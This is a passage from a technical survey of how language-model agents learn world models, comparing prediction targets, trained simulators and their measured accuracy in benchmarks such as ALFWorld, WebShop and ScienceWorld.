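Rollouts from a trained policy also become repetitive. As part of the same method, the researchers returned to random steps and sampled the policy up to eight times to find an action it had not taken there. In ALFWorld, they found one in only 40% to 61% of cases. In the rest, the policy gave the same action every time, so its ordinary rollouts would provide little data about the alternatives. Some methods train on only a selection of the transitions.

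Training on an existing log requires no access to the environment, so it can't do any damage there. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trains its simulator on large-scale interaction data. But a log contains only what the recorded agents did, so predictions may be poor for an agent that behaves differently.

### The Early Experience datasets

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset for each of their eight environments. The prediction examples in the table below include the outcomes of the expert's own actions, except in tau-bench.

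| Environment | Expert steps | Prediction examples | Alternatives at each expert step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21,031 | 189,279 | 8 drawn at random from the permitted actions |
| WebShop | 15,464 | 122,954 | Model proposals at three levels of randomness, plus up to 5 random permitted actions |
| ScienceWorld | 14,506 | about 58,000 | 3 drawn at random from the permitted actions |
| SearchQA | 7,691 | about 7,700 in training | 30 search queries from the model |
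| WebArena | 7,044 | 42,264 | 5 from the model |
| tau-bench | 5,239 | up to 26,195 | 5 from the model, without the expert's tool |
| TravelPlanner | 1,395 | over 70,000 | Every valid action |
| BFCLv3 | 1,264 | 13,168 | 10 from the model |

The untrained model proposed all the alternative actions in only four of the eight environments. The random actions in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld show how the environment works but are not a sample of the mistakes the model tends to make. The gains in those two environments therefore did not depend on the agent studying its own typical errors.

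In tau-bench, the researchers removed the expert's tool from the list before the model chose, to make it explore other tools. The model in the earlier example may have called the non-existent `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip` because it was guessing the name of the removed tool. Because the expert's tool was removed, the data also probably contain few cases of the right tool with the wrong arguments, a mistake that a customer-service agent could easily make.

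For SearchQA, thirty queries at each of 7,691 steps would make up to 230,730 predictions. According to the training details, though, the prediction stage used data from the expert trajectories in a one-to-one ratio with the imitation data, so most of the sampled queries were apparently never used in training.

Across environments, more prediction data per expert step did not always come with a larger gain. TravelPlanner had about 50 prediction examples for each expert step and WebShop only eight, yet IWM's largest gain came on WebShop. The environments differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of data quantity, so Zhang and colleagues varied the number of alternatives, $K$, within the same environment.

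With the 8B Llama, IWM improved steadily as $K$ grew. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives and gained little from more. The researchers attribute the difference to two problems. A large set of alternatives sometimes includes other actions that lead to success, which weakens the contrast with the expert's choice, and the model has trouble reasoning about many actions and outcomes at once. Neither problem affects prediction, because the outcomes of good and bad alternatives are equally valid targets.

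Every extra alternative still requires one more action in the environment for each expert step, and it uses up training time under the equal-update rule described earlier. In tau-bench, going from five alternatives per step to six would leave none of the training budget for imitation. A larger $K$ therefore needs either a bigger budget or a prediction stage that samples only part of the data.

### How accurate a trained simulator becomes

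Zhang and colleagues measured how well their agents completed tasks, but not how accurately they predicted observations. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures prediction accuracy in detail, using language models trained as separate simulators. Its results are best read as a guide to how accurate predictions can become when a model is trained only to predict. A policy that also has to choose actions may predict less accurately, especially after a final stage of imitation training.

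The study covers five environments. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld (a generator of small text-adventure games) follow fixed rules. WebShop and StableToolBench are more open-ended. In StableToolBench, the simulator must predict what an online service will return when an agent calls it.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play through the tasks. They gathered 40,000 trajectories in each of the three rule-based environments and 70,000 in WebShop, each up to 50 turns long, and kept both failures and successes. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 single calls from a public dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to predict the next observation and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if both parts matched the real result exactly.

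| Simulator | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Trained Qwen 7B | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |
| Trained Llama 8B | 99.7 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 49.3 |

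The small trained models beat much larger models from 2025 that had only instructions and a few examples. This fits Zhu's view that language models learn something about the world from general text and predict consequences better after training on interaction data. Part of the gap comes from format, because a prompted model can predict an action's effect correctly but phrase it differently from the environment. Exact matching is a particularly strict test in TextWorld, where several sentences can describe the same state. In StableToolBench, the trained models' predictions had a word-overlap score (F1) of about 79%, so they were much closer to the true output than their exact-match scores suggest.

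The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have another explanation besides training. The researchers gave the simulator a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see. One ALFWorld prompt lists the contents of every closed cabinet and states that the microwave contains an apple, so the simulator can predict what appears when the agent opens the microwave by reading the prompt. A policy acting as its own world model has no such list, so it could not be expected to reach 99.9%.

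### Errors over a long rollout

An agent that practises inside a simulator relies on many predictions in a row. If errors were independent, a simulator with 98.6% accuracy per step would complete 30 steps without an error only 66% of the time ($0.986^{30} \approx 0.66$). But some errors are harmless, such as a wrong detail about an object the task doesn't involve.

To measure the simulator errors that affect task success, Li and colleagues had seven agents carry out tasks in the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulator worked about as well as plans made in the real environment. These are the averages for the Qwen simulator, with success rates in percent.

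| Environment | Real environment | Inside the simulator | Replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

The simulator stayed quite accurate over long rollouts in the three rule-based environments, though in two of them it again had the advantage of seeing the full starting state. In TextWorld, it sometimes overstated how often actions would succeed. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model than GPT-4o, completed every task in the simulator, but its actions succeeded only 69.4% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the real environment.

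Results were worse on WebShop because the simulator had to invent search results, so an agent might choose a product that did not appear in the real shop. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator could evidently predict how the shop's pages behaved and lacked only information about which products were for sale.

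### More data, larger models and different agents

The amount of data a simulator needs depends on the environment. Li and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model on between 1,000 and 160,000 examples. Accuracy in the three rule-based environments levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories. WebShop accuracy improved up to about 70,000, and StableToolBench accuracy was still rising at 160,000 samples. Similarly, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of what there was to learn in the rule-based environments, while accuracy in the open-ended ones kept improving with model size.

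These amounts are large compared with the Early Experience datasets. A trajectory can run to 50 turns, so 20,000 trajectories may contain several hundred thousand transitions, whereas Zhang and colleagues had 189,279 for ALFWorld. Their agents still improved, so a policy may benefit from prediction training well before its predictions stop improving.

Data from one environment can improve predictions in another. With 1,000 trajectories from each environment, a simulator trained on several environments together was usually more accurate than one trained on a single environment, particularly in TextWorld and WebShop. Separate training gave better predictions only in StableToolBench. The simulators also worked in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, where success rates inside the simulator stayed close to the real ones. This is a weaker test of generalization than it appears, because a description of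 each new room's contents removes much of the difficulty.

It is harder to collect data that covers the range of agent behaviour than to collect enough data. All the training trajectories came from GPT-4o, and the simulator was less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In ScienceWorld, the Qwen simulator had a consistency ratio of 0.70 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.07 with GPT-4.1. The researchers attribute this to weaker agents taking irrelevant actions and ending up in situations that the training data do not cover.

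Li and colleagues tested whether data from several agents works better than data from one. They trained one ScienceWorld simulator on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories and another on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, from 0.49 to 0.81. They conclude that diverse behaviour is crucial, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds in ScienceWorld. Its replayed success rate rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, a gain of about eight tasks out of roughly 200. The average replayed success rate across the four agents that contributed no training data hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%.

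The mixed data did change how often these agents succeeded in the simulator. With data from GPT-4o alone, they completed 25.9% of tasks there, well below their real rate of 37.2%. With mixed data, they completed 43.5%, somewhat above the real rate. This problem is milder for an implicit world model, which mainly needs to predict the outcomes of the agent's own actions. But those actions change as the agent learns, so data from the start of training may no longer match its behaviour at the end.

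### Three tests of usefulness

Accurate predictions are worth having only if they help an agent. Li and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The first use was to check a purchase before making it. In WebShop, clicking "Buy Now" ends the episode, so the agent cannot undo a mistake. The agent therefore simulated the purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise, the agent continued shopping, up to a maximum number of checks. The table gives the success rates for four of the seven agents.

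| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents improved at every limit, but the strongest gained little. At best, GPT-5 completed five or six more tasks out of 200. More checks did not always help. The researchers suggest that each check makes the simulator's predictions less reliable by adding text to the agent's context and changing how the agent behaves.

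In the second test, the simulator generated training data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7B Qwen agent on 1,000 successful trajectories from either the real environment or the simulator. In ScienceWorld, the simulated trajectories worked as well as the real ones, and combining the two sets worked better than using either alone. Simulated data were also competitive in WebShop. The simulator also labelled which of its own trajectories were successful, and it evidently made too few false judgements to spoil the data. It had already been trained on at least 40,000 real trajectories, so it had not yet saved any resources. It would do so only if it went on to generate many more trajectories or simulate tasks that were expensive to run for real.

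The last test is the closest to implicit world modelling. A 7B Qwen agent learned to predict observations from 1,000 trajectories, then to imitate actions from 1,000 trajectories, and finally trained with GRPO. It finished with higher success rates in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than a comparison agent that skipped the prediction stage. Li and colleagues report a gain of 15% in ScienceWorld in the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2026. This supports the results of Zhang and colleagues with a different set of trajectories. However, the comparison agent did not get extra updates to replace the missing stage, so additional training could account for some of the gain.

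### What the history cannot reveal

More training cannot remove every prediction error. Suppose a closed microwave is equally likely to contain any of four objects. No model that sees only the agent's history can name the object correctly more than a quarter of the time, and its average loss on that choice cannot fall below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. In general, the highest possible exact-match accuracy and the lowest possible average loss are

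$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{o}\, p(o \mid h_t, a_t)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $p$ is the true probability of each observation given the history and the action. More data can bring a model closer to these limits, but only more information in the context can change them.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* measures how much this matters in ALFWorld. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a world model on 48,000 transitions, this time without giving it the contents of the closed containers. They tested it on 1,500 transitions from other games.

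| Kind of observation | Share of transitions | Predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from what the agent has already seen | 71% | 99.7% |
| Reveals objects not seen before | 20% | 26% |
| "Nothing happens" | 9% | not reported |

The model had learned the rules of the house almost perfectly, and nearly all its difficulty was with predicting the hidden contents. Its overall accuracy was between 76% and 85%, depending on how well it predicted "Nothing happens". Li and colleagues' simulators scored above 99% in the same environment. They were larger and had more data, but the list of hidden contents probably accounts for most of the difference.

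Even an inexact prediction can be useful. Knowing which objects usually belong in which places can help an agent decide where to search first, even if it can't list everything in a drawer. One test measured how well the model could predict whether the object the agent was looking for would turn up. The untrained model had an AUC of 0.62 and the trained model 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the object is present than to one where it is absent.

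These proportions also affect how much an agent learns from each transition. Once an agent knows the rules of ALFWorld, it learns little from about seven observations in ten, which is why some methods filter out easy samples. The tokens that still have a high loss mostly name hidden objects. By training on them, the agent can learn what rooms usually contain, but it may also memorize the contents of particular training rooms.

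### States too large for a prompt

In ALFWorld, a page of text is enough to put everything hidden in the house into the prompt. The state of a company's digital workspace is much larger and may include millions of files, along with system logs and the settings of many services. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* that this much information does not fit in a prompt and that privacy rules may keep some of it out of reach. Trying alternative actions from expert states is also hard, because nobody can easily copy or reset such a workspace, and a file deleted in one attempt is missing in every other attempt.

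The researchers let the simulator look up details of the workspace instead of relying on a summary. A summary might fit, but whoever prepares it has to know in advance which details will matter. To predict the result of an action without carrying it out, the simulator can first send up to six read-only queries to the real environment. It can also run a short program to work out the exact output, for instance when the action would replace a phrase throughout a document.

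Looking things up one at a time has a large theoretical advantage when each fact points to the next. A customer record may identify an account, the account a policy, and the policy an exception that decides the outcome. Suppose there are $D$ such lookups, with $K$ possibilities at each (here $K$ is not the number of alternative actions). A simulator that can choose each query after reading the last answer needs at most $D + 1$ reads. One that has to choose all its queries beforehand needs at least

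$$\left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) K^{D}$$

reads, where $\delta$ is the error rate it may have and $\beta$ is the length of the answer in bits. With three lookups, ten possibilities at each, a 10% error rate and a 20-bit answer, the numbers are 4 and 850. Real records are rarely arranged so awkwardly, and a good search tool could narrow the choice, but the example shows why a fixed summary may omit the decisive fact.

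In the experiments, an agent simulated one or more complete attempts at a task, chose the most promising, and carried it out in the real environment. One comparison tested two simulators, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with read-only queries and Qwen-AgentWorld, a version of the same model trained extensively in prediction. Agents using the simulator with queries scored 12.4 points higher on average. With a single simulated attempt, they completed 63.2% of tau-bench's retail tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents using Qwen-AgentWorld. The difference was much smaller on office tasks involving a single application, at 61.3% against 60.2%.

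Only one of these simulators could query the live environment, so the result doesn't show that prediction training is ineffective. It is more like the WebShop result, where real search results removed most of the inconsistency. A policy that learns to predict from its own context is like the simulator without queries, because it also predicts without consulting the live environment.

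## Should the agent predict the raw observation, a summary of it, or something else?

A web page or a set of search results can run to thousands of tokens, so researchers often rewrite an observation before they train the agent to predict it. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, express the choice as a function $g$ that turns the next observation into the training target. The prediction loss becomes

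$$\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) = -\sum \log p_\theta\big(g(o_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big).$$

If $g$ is the identity function, the target is the raw text. Otherwise, $g$ might extract what changed or write a summary. It may also need the context as input, since listing the changes to a page requires the old page. The choice of $g$ affects only what the agent is trained to predict, and the agent still reads full observations when it acts.

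### Why a raw page is a poor target

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) represents WebArena pages as accessibility trees, which are structured lists of a page's text, links and buttons. These trees average about 4,000 tokens. A click often changes only a small part of the tree, such as a drop-down menu, so a model that predicts the whole page mostly copies text from its input.

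Copied text is at least easy to predict. Text that the agent has no way of knowing causes more trouble. Suppose a 4,000-token page has 3,800 copied tokens, which the model predicts with probability 0.99 each. Another 180 tokens name products the agent has never seen, with probability 0.05 each, and 20 tokens show what the click did, with probability 0.5 each. The loss is then

$$\underbrace{3800 \times 0.010}_{\text{copied: } 38} + \underbrace{180 \times 3.00}_{\text{product names: } 539} + \underbrace{20 \times 0.69}_{\text{effect of the click: } 14} \approx 591.$$

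The effect of the click, which the agent needs to learn, accounts for about 2% of the loss. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because cross-entropy adds up the loss on every token without weighting tokens by importance. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen et al., 2026) makes the same objection and keeps only the parts of an observation that support the agent's next response.

Search results are an extreme case of raw observations that contain irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues got disappointing results when they trained agents to predict the documents that a SearchQA query would retrieve. They attribute this to the many tokens that had little to do with the query, and they switched to predicting summaries. They give no scores comparing the two.

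### Summaries in the Early Experience study

Zhang and colleagues also used summaries for their two web environments. In WebShop, the targets are descriptions of the next page that average 345 characters (two or three sentences). In WebArena, the model being trained writes the summaries itself and is given the task to help it keep the relevant information and drop the rest.

In one of the paper's WebShop examples, the agent must buy blue wireless Bluetooth headphones for less than \$130. It is on the page for a pair of children's headphones. The page has ten colour options, a long product title, a price of \$24.99, links to the description, features and reviews, and a "Buy Now" button. The paper gives the targets for three possible actions.

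| Action | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Click "non-ears blue" | A product page with colour, size and quantity options, a "Buy Now" button and links back |
| Click "< Prev" | A page of search results for Bluetooth headphones, with titles, prices and product IDs |
| Click "Buy Now" | A thank-you page with the product's ID, the chosen options and a reward score |

An agent trained on these targets can learn how the shop's pages connect and which click ends the episode. It doesn't have to guess product names or prices.

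Summaries can also be incomplete or wrong. The first one leaves out the price and the fact that the blue option is now selected, which was the purpose of the click. It also lists size and quantity options, although the page where the agent clicked offers only colours, so the agent may learn to expect menus that aren't there. The third summary includes the fact that the final page shows a reward score, but not the score itself. Omitting the score keeps rewards out of the training, but it also removes the only text that would show whether the agent had bought the right thing.

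A summary loses nothing important if any two observations with the same summary leave the agent equally able to finish the task. The colour example fails this test because a page where the click registered and a page where it didn't could have the same summary, but only the first is ready for the purchase.

Summaries can add information as well as lose it. In a WebArena example, the agent clicks a "Filters" button, and the summary includes the guess that this "likely opened the filter/search area". The model wrote that guess and then trained on it. In a BFCLv3 example, the target for sixteen commands that would not help with the task, including `cat` and `sort`, is "Cannot help fulfill the user's task." This is a judgment of the action, not a message that a terminal would print. If the training data contained many such targets, the gains on BFCLv3 did not come from prediction alone.

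Zhang and colleagues do not report training on raw pages in WebShop or WebArena, so we can't separate the effect of the summaries from the effect of prediction in their results. Cai and colleagues make a direct comparison. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on recorded trajectories from four environments at once, including the text-based crafting game TextCraft. All versions finished with the same imitation training. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

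| Prediction target | TextCraft | ScienceWorld | WebShop | ALFWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 31.7 | 70.2 | 94.5 | 33.3 | 61.1 |
| Raw observation | 31.3 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 30.2 | 59.6 |
| Summary | 32.3 | 84.2 | 94.5 | 20.0 | 61.4 |
| Agent-authored target (described below) | 35.7 | 91.2 | 97.5 | 36.0 | 69.3 |

In WebShop, predicting raw pages made the agent worse, and predicting summaries only brought it back to its original performance. In ALFWorld, where the replies are already short, summarizing them lowered performance by another 10 points. In ScienceWorld, raw text worked well and summaries worked somewhat better. The best choice of $g$ evidently depends on the environment, so summarizing everything is a bad default.

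Unlike the Early Experience training data, the data in this test contained only the recorded actions and no alternatives to them, so the agents saw few failures. That may be why predicting raw observations helped less here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Predicting only what changed

An ordinary summary of a web page is shorter than the page, but it may still mostly describe things that were there before the agent acted. In 2024, Chae and colleagues proposed a prediction target that focuses on what changed, which they call transition-focused observation abstraction.

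1. List the elements of the old page and the new page, each with its name, its role (such as link or button) and its position.
2. Give every possible pairing of an old element with a new one a cost, which depends on whether their names and roles agree and how far apart they are.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the set of pairings with the lowest total cost.
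4. Turn the result into a list of elements that the action updated, deleted or added.
5. Have a language model rewrite the list as a short description in ordinary language.

Suppose a shopper picks a larger size, the price rises from \$20 to \$22, and the line "In stock" appears. The algorithm matches the title, menu and buttons to their old versions, which leaves the updated price and the added line. The target is then a sentence describing those two changes. If the algorithm finds no new elements, or too many, the target is the full new page.

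Chae and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on these descriptions as a separate world model, which an agent used to compare candidate actions. On 200 WebArena tasks, the agent completed 22.0% with this model, 14.5% with a model trained on full pages, and 18.0% when it scored actions without predicted outcomes. The model trained on full pages was therefore worse than no world model. The researchers did not test an ordinary summary of the new page, so the gain could come from the shorter targets or from the focus on changes.

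The trained model's predictions still covered only 43% of the sentences in the true descriptions, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with about 34% for untrained GPT models. In 42% of the 50 wrong predictions the researchers sorted by type, the model had invented elements, such as products the shop did not sell. In 26%, it had misunderstood how a part of the page worked. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful, such as a prediction that the user would see "a comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities".

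Vague predictions are a particular risk with free-form targets. A model that has learned from loosely worded descriptions can offer a general remark about a page's layout, which would fail if it had to reproduce the page word for word. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) guards against this in its instructions for judging predictions, which allow minor details to be missing but count a generic description as a bad prediction. Methods that use numerical representations of the predicted and real observations to score how similar their meanings are also don't require exact wording.

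Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, also train a model to predict changes, but they need a complete page at the end. Their agent practises on simulated websites, so it must have a page to click on. They split the prediction into two parts. The world model first describes the changes $\Delta$ that the action will cause, and then applies those changes to the current page to write out the next one. Training covers only the first part:

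$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = -\sum \log p_\phi(r, \Delta \mid I, o_t, a_t),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $r$ is a passage of reasoning that leads to the changes, and $\phi$ marks the weights of a separate model. For the second part, the researchers rely on the model's existing ability to edit text as instructed. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning and the descriptions after seeing the real next page, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model to produce them without seeing it.

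Describing only the changes works best when most of the page stays the same. For actions that alter part of a page, the predicted changes matched the reference descriptions 97% of the time. About 36% of the transitions in the dataset load a substantially different page, where a list of changes has no advantage because nearly everything is new. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 grade these predictions on four criteria. They averaged 3.4 points out of 4, and about 12% were completely wrong. An agent trained in this simulator completed 31.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 20.9% when an untrained GPT-oss-120b did the simulating. This supports training the simulator, but it doesn't show that describing changes is better than predicting whole pages, because neither simulator was trained to predict whole pages directly.

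### Letting the agent ask what it needs to know

All the targets so far depend on what one action happened to reveal. Cai and colleagues argue that this can leave out what the agent most needs to understand. In one of their ALFWorld examples, the agent has to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet, and is holding the cup in front of a closed microwave. If it heats the cup, the observation is "You heat the cup 1 using the microwave 1." This doesn't show that the microwave can stay closed, or that the cup stays in the agent's hand. An agent that doesn't know this might waste turns opening the door and looking for the cup inside.

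Their method, Agent-Authored World Modeling (AAWM), writes targets that answer the agent's own questions. It has four stages.

1. **The agent states what it believes and what it doesn't know.** At each step of a recorded trajectory, the model being trained writes three beliefs about how the environment works and three open questions whose answers could change its next action.
2. **A search finds evidence.** Each of the six statements serves as a query over a collection of recorded transitions and retrieves three of them, always from other episodes.
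3. **A larger model writes the target.** Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, receives the six statements, the 18 retrieved records and the outcomes of four actions from the current situation. It writes a paragraph that corrects mistaken beliefs, answers the questions where it can, and explains the rules that matter for the task. Its instructions forbid it to suggest actions or plans.
4. **The agent learns to write that paragraph.**

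The search uses maximal marginal relevance, a method that avoids retrieving several copies of the same fact. It picks records one at a time. With $q$ as the query, $c$ as a candidate record and $S$ as the records already chosen, each candidate gets the score

$$0.5\,\langle q, c\rangle - 0.5\,\max_{s \in S}\langle c, s\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets measure how similar two texts are. A record scores well if it is relevant to the query and unlike the others.

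If $y_t$ is the finished paragraph, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{A}}(\theta) = -\sum \log p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t).$$

The agent learns to recall the rules that apply to its situation, including what several different actions would do, rather than to predict the result of one particular action. The prediction is not conditioned on an action, and $y_t$ is not a function of the next observation alone. Calling this a "world model" stretches the term, though the knowledge is still about the consequences of actions and ends up in the policy's weights.

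In the microwave example, the target explains that heating works with the door closed and that the cup stays in hand. In a WebShop example that shows the contrast with summaries, the task calls for men's loungewear in medium and a colour called "multi 9", and the action is a click on "medium". The summary target describes both the size and the colour as selected, even though the agent has not chosen a colour, so an agent that trusted it could easily buy the wrong one. The AAWM target explains that words in a search query do not set a product's options, so the agent has to select each one on the product page.

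### How well agent-authored targets work

Cai and colleagues compared AAWM with IWM and with agents that had no prediction stage. Following Zhang and colleagues, they used raw observations as IWM targets for ALFWorld and summaries for WebShop. Both methods used the same transitions, collected from the recorded action and three alternatives at every step. Before reinforcement learning, the agents imitated only 32 expert trajectories. Each cell gives success rates for no prediction stage, IWM and AAWM, in that order.

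| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, imitation only | 12.0 / 3.1 / 24.7 | 4.2 / 2.1 / 10.7 |
| 1.5B, imitation then GRPO | 74.0 / 76.8 / 83.1 | 59.4 / 67.2 / 73.4 |
| 7B, imitation then GRPO | 84.6 / 86.7 / 90.1 | 70.6 / 73.2 / 76.6 |
| 1.5B, GRPO without imitation | 71.6 / 13.2 / 70.6 | 58.6 / 54.2 / 63.8 |

With the smaller model, the AAWM agent beat the IWM agent after GRPO by 6.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.2 on WebShop. Its lead on ALFWorld was largest on harder kinds of task, cooling an object (11.0 points) and placing two objects (10.6), while IWM was about a point ahead on simple pick-and-place tasks. The larger model showed the same overall pattern with smaller gaps. Each figure is an average of three runs. The smaller model's WebShop results have standard deviations of around 4 points, so the exact size of AAWM's lead there is uncertain.

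The low IWM scores before GRPO seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that IWM always helped. The amount of imitation probably explains much of the difference. The 32 ALFWorld trajectories here contain 429 steps, about a fiftieth of the expert data they used. Prediction training teaches a model to write like the environment, and 429 examples may be too few to make it act like an agent again. An AAWM target reads more like the reasoning an agent might do before acting, so it may interfere less with acting. The last row of the table, where there was no imitation, fits this explanation. The IWM agent reached only 13.2% on ALFWorld, while the AAWM agent did about as well as one trained only with GRPO.

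Some of AAWM's lead may therefore come from preserving the ability to act rather than from better knowledge of the environment. But it can't all come from that, because in the earlier test on four environments, where the agents imitated 8,844 trajectories, AAWM still beat raw prediction by 9.7 points overall and summaries by 7.9.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method, using the 1.5B model without GRPO.

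| Training target | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Full AAWM | 24.7 | 10.7 |
| AAWM without retrieved records | 19.3 | 7.5 |
| AAWM without beliefs and questions | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| Lesson written in hindsight from the same evidence | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning written without evidence | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Description of what changed | 9.4 | 5.7 |

Retrieval and the agent's questions each account for only part of the gain. A lesson that the 30B model wrote from the same evidence produced about two thirds of the improvement on ALFWorld, but less than a third on WebShop. Describing only what changed did worse than plain imitation on ALFWorld, although that result comes from a single run.

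Using one belief and one question instead of three of each lowered the ALFWorld score to 10.7%, below both plain imitation and the version with no questions. Cai and colleagues suggest that a single statement may not cover everything the agent needs to know, but that doesn't explain why one question would be worse than none. Going from three to five added about a point in each environment.

### The cost and reliability of written targets

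A 30B model that writes lessons for a 1.5B agent could pass on its own knowledge. To check this, the researchers had a 7B Qwen model write the lessons for a 7B agent. Without GRPO, that agent scored 52.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 53.4% when the 30B model wrote the lessons and 49.6% with IWM. On WebShop the scores were 13.0%, 16.3% and 9.1%. The larger writer therefore made little difference on ALFWorld but helped more on WebShop, where it has more product information to combine. With the 7B writer, the lead over IWM on ALFWorld shrinks to less than 3 points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers did not have the 1.5B model write its own lessons, so the 1.5B agent's larger gains may owe more to the 30B model.

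AAWM trains on less text than IWM because it has one target for each situation instead of one for each of four actions. It used 46% fewer target tokens on ALFWorld and 71% fewer on WebShop, and it still performed better when both methods trained on the same number of tokens. But producing those targets takes a lot of computation. For ALFWorld, the language models read and wrote about 51 million tokens to produce 1.8 million tokens of finished paragraphs.

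The paragraphs can also be wrong. Three language models checked a sample of them against the retrieved evidence and judged 80% to be factually correct by majority vote. People who checked a smaller sample put the figure at 70%. Two of the WebShop targets printed in the paper seem to disagree. According to one, the shop's search ignores colour, size and price limits, while the other refers to "filtered search results" that keep the same filters when the agent returns to them. A raw observation is a true record of what the environment returned. AAWM trains the agent on text that is more relevant but false perhaps a fifth to a third of the time, and the agent still performs better.

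### Good predictions and good decisions

The argument behind these methods predates language agents. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that researchers train a world model to assign high probability to observed transitions but judge it by the reward an agent earns with it. They called this gap objective mismatch.

Their clearest experiment used cart-pole, a simple control task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They started with a model that earned a reward of 176 when a planner used it to choose actions. Then they searched for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood on test data rose slightly. The altered model made a small error at a moment when the choice of action mattered a lot,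 but that error had little effect on the average over all predictions.

A web agent can have the same problem. A model might predict 3,999 of a page's 4,000 tokens correctly but miss the one that shows whether the right colour is selected. It would score almost perfectly on the usual measure, yet be less useful for shopping than a model that got the colour right and half the page wrong.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews a large body of work on the problem and concludes that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the agent's actions. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent with an accurate model can still act badly if it seeks out the few situations where the model is wrong, while an agent with a poor model can act well if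 it never reaches the situations that would expose the model's flaws. The paper proposes training the model and the policy on a single objective, so that improving either one raises a guaranteed minimum on the expected reward.

This argument only partly applies to implicit world modelling. In the cart-pole experiment, a planner used the model at every step, so a wrong prediction led directly to a wrong action. An IWM agent doesn't normally use its predictions when it acts. It can benefit from learning what a page depends on even if it predicts the page badly, and an error in one token need not mislead it. Instead, the mismatch does harm by using up training on text that teaches the policy nothing, as happened with raw WebShop pages.

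Lambert and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to earn more reward when they measured accuracy on expert trajectories. The relationship broke down when the test data covered the whole range of possible states, including many that a competent agent would never visit. This suggests that an agent can benefit a good deal from plain prediction if the transitions come from situations that matter for its task, as they do when it branches off from expert recordings.

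Raw observations have other advantages. They take no extra work to produce, contain no summarizer errors, and don't commit the agent to one idea of what is relevant. A summary may drop a detail that is unimportant for the current task but essential for a later one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* keeps the raw next observation as its target in all seven of its domains, which range from web search and terminals to phones and desktop computers. This is partly because its model is meant to serve as a simulator, which has to return what the real environment would, including anything the agent needs to click on.

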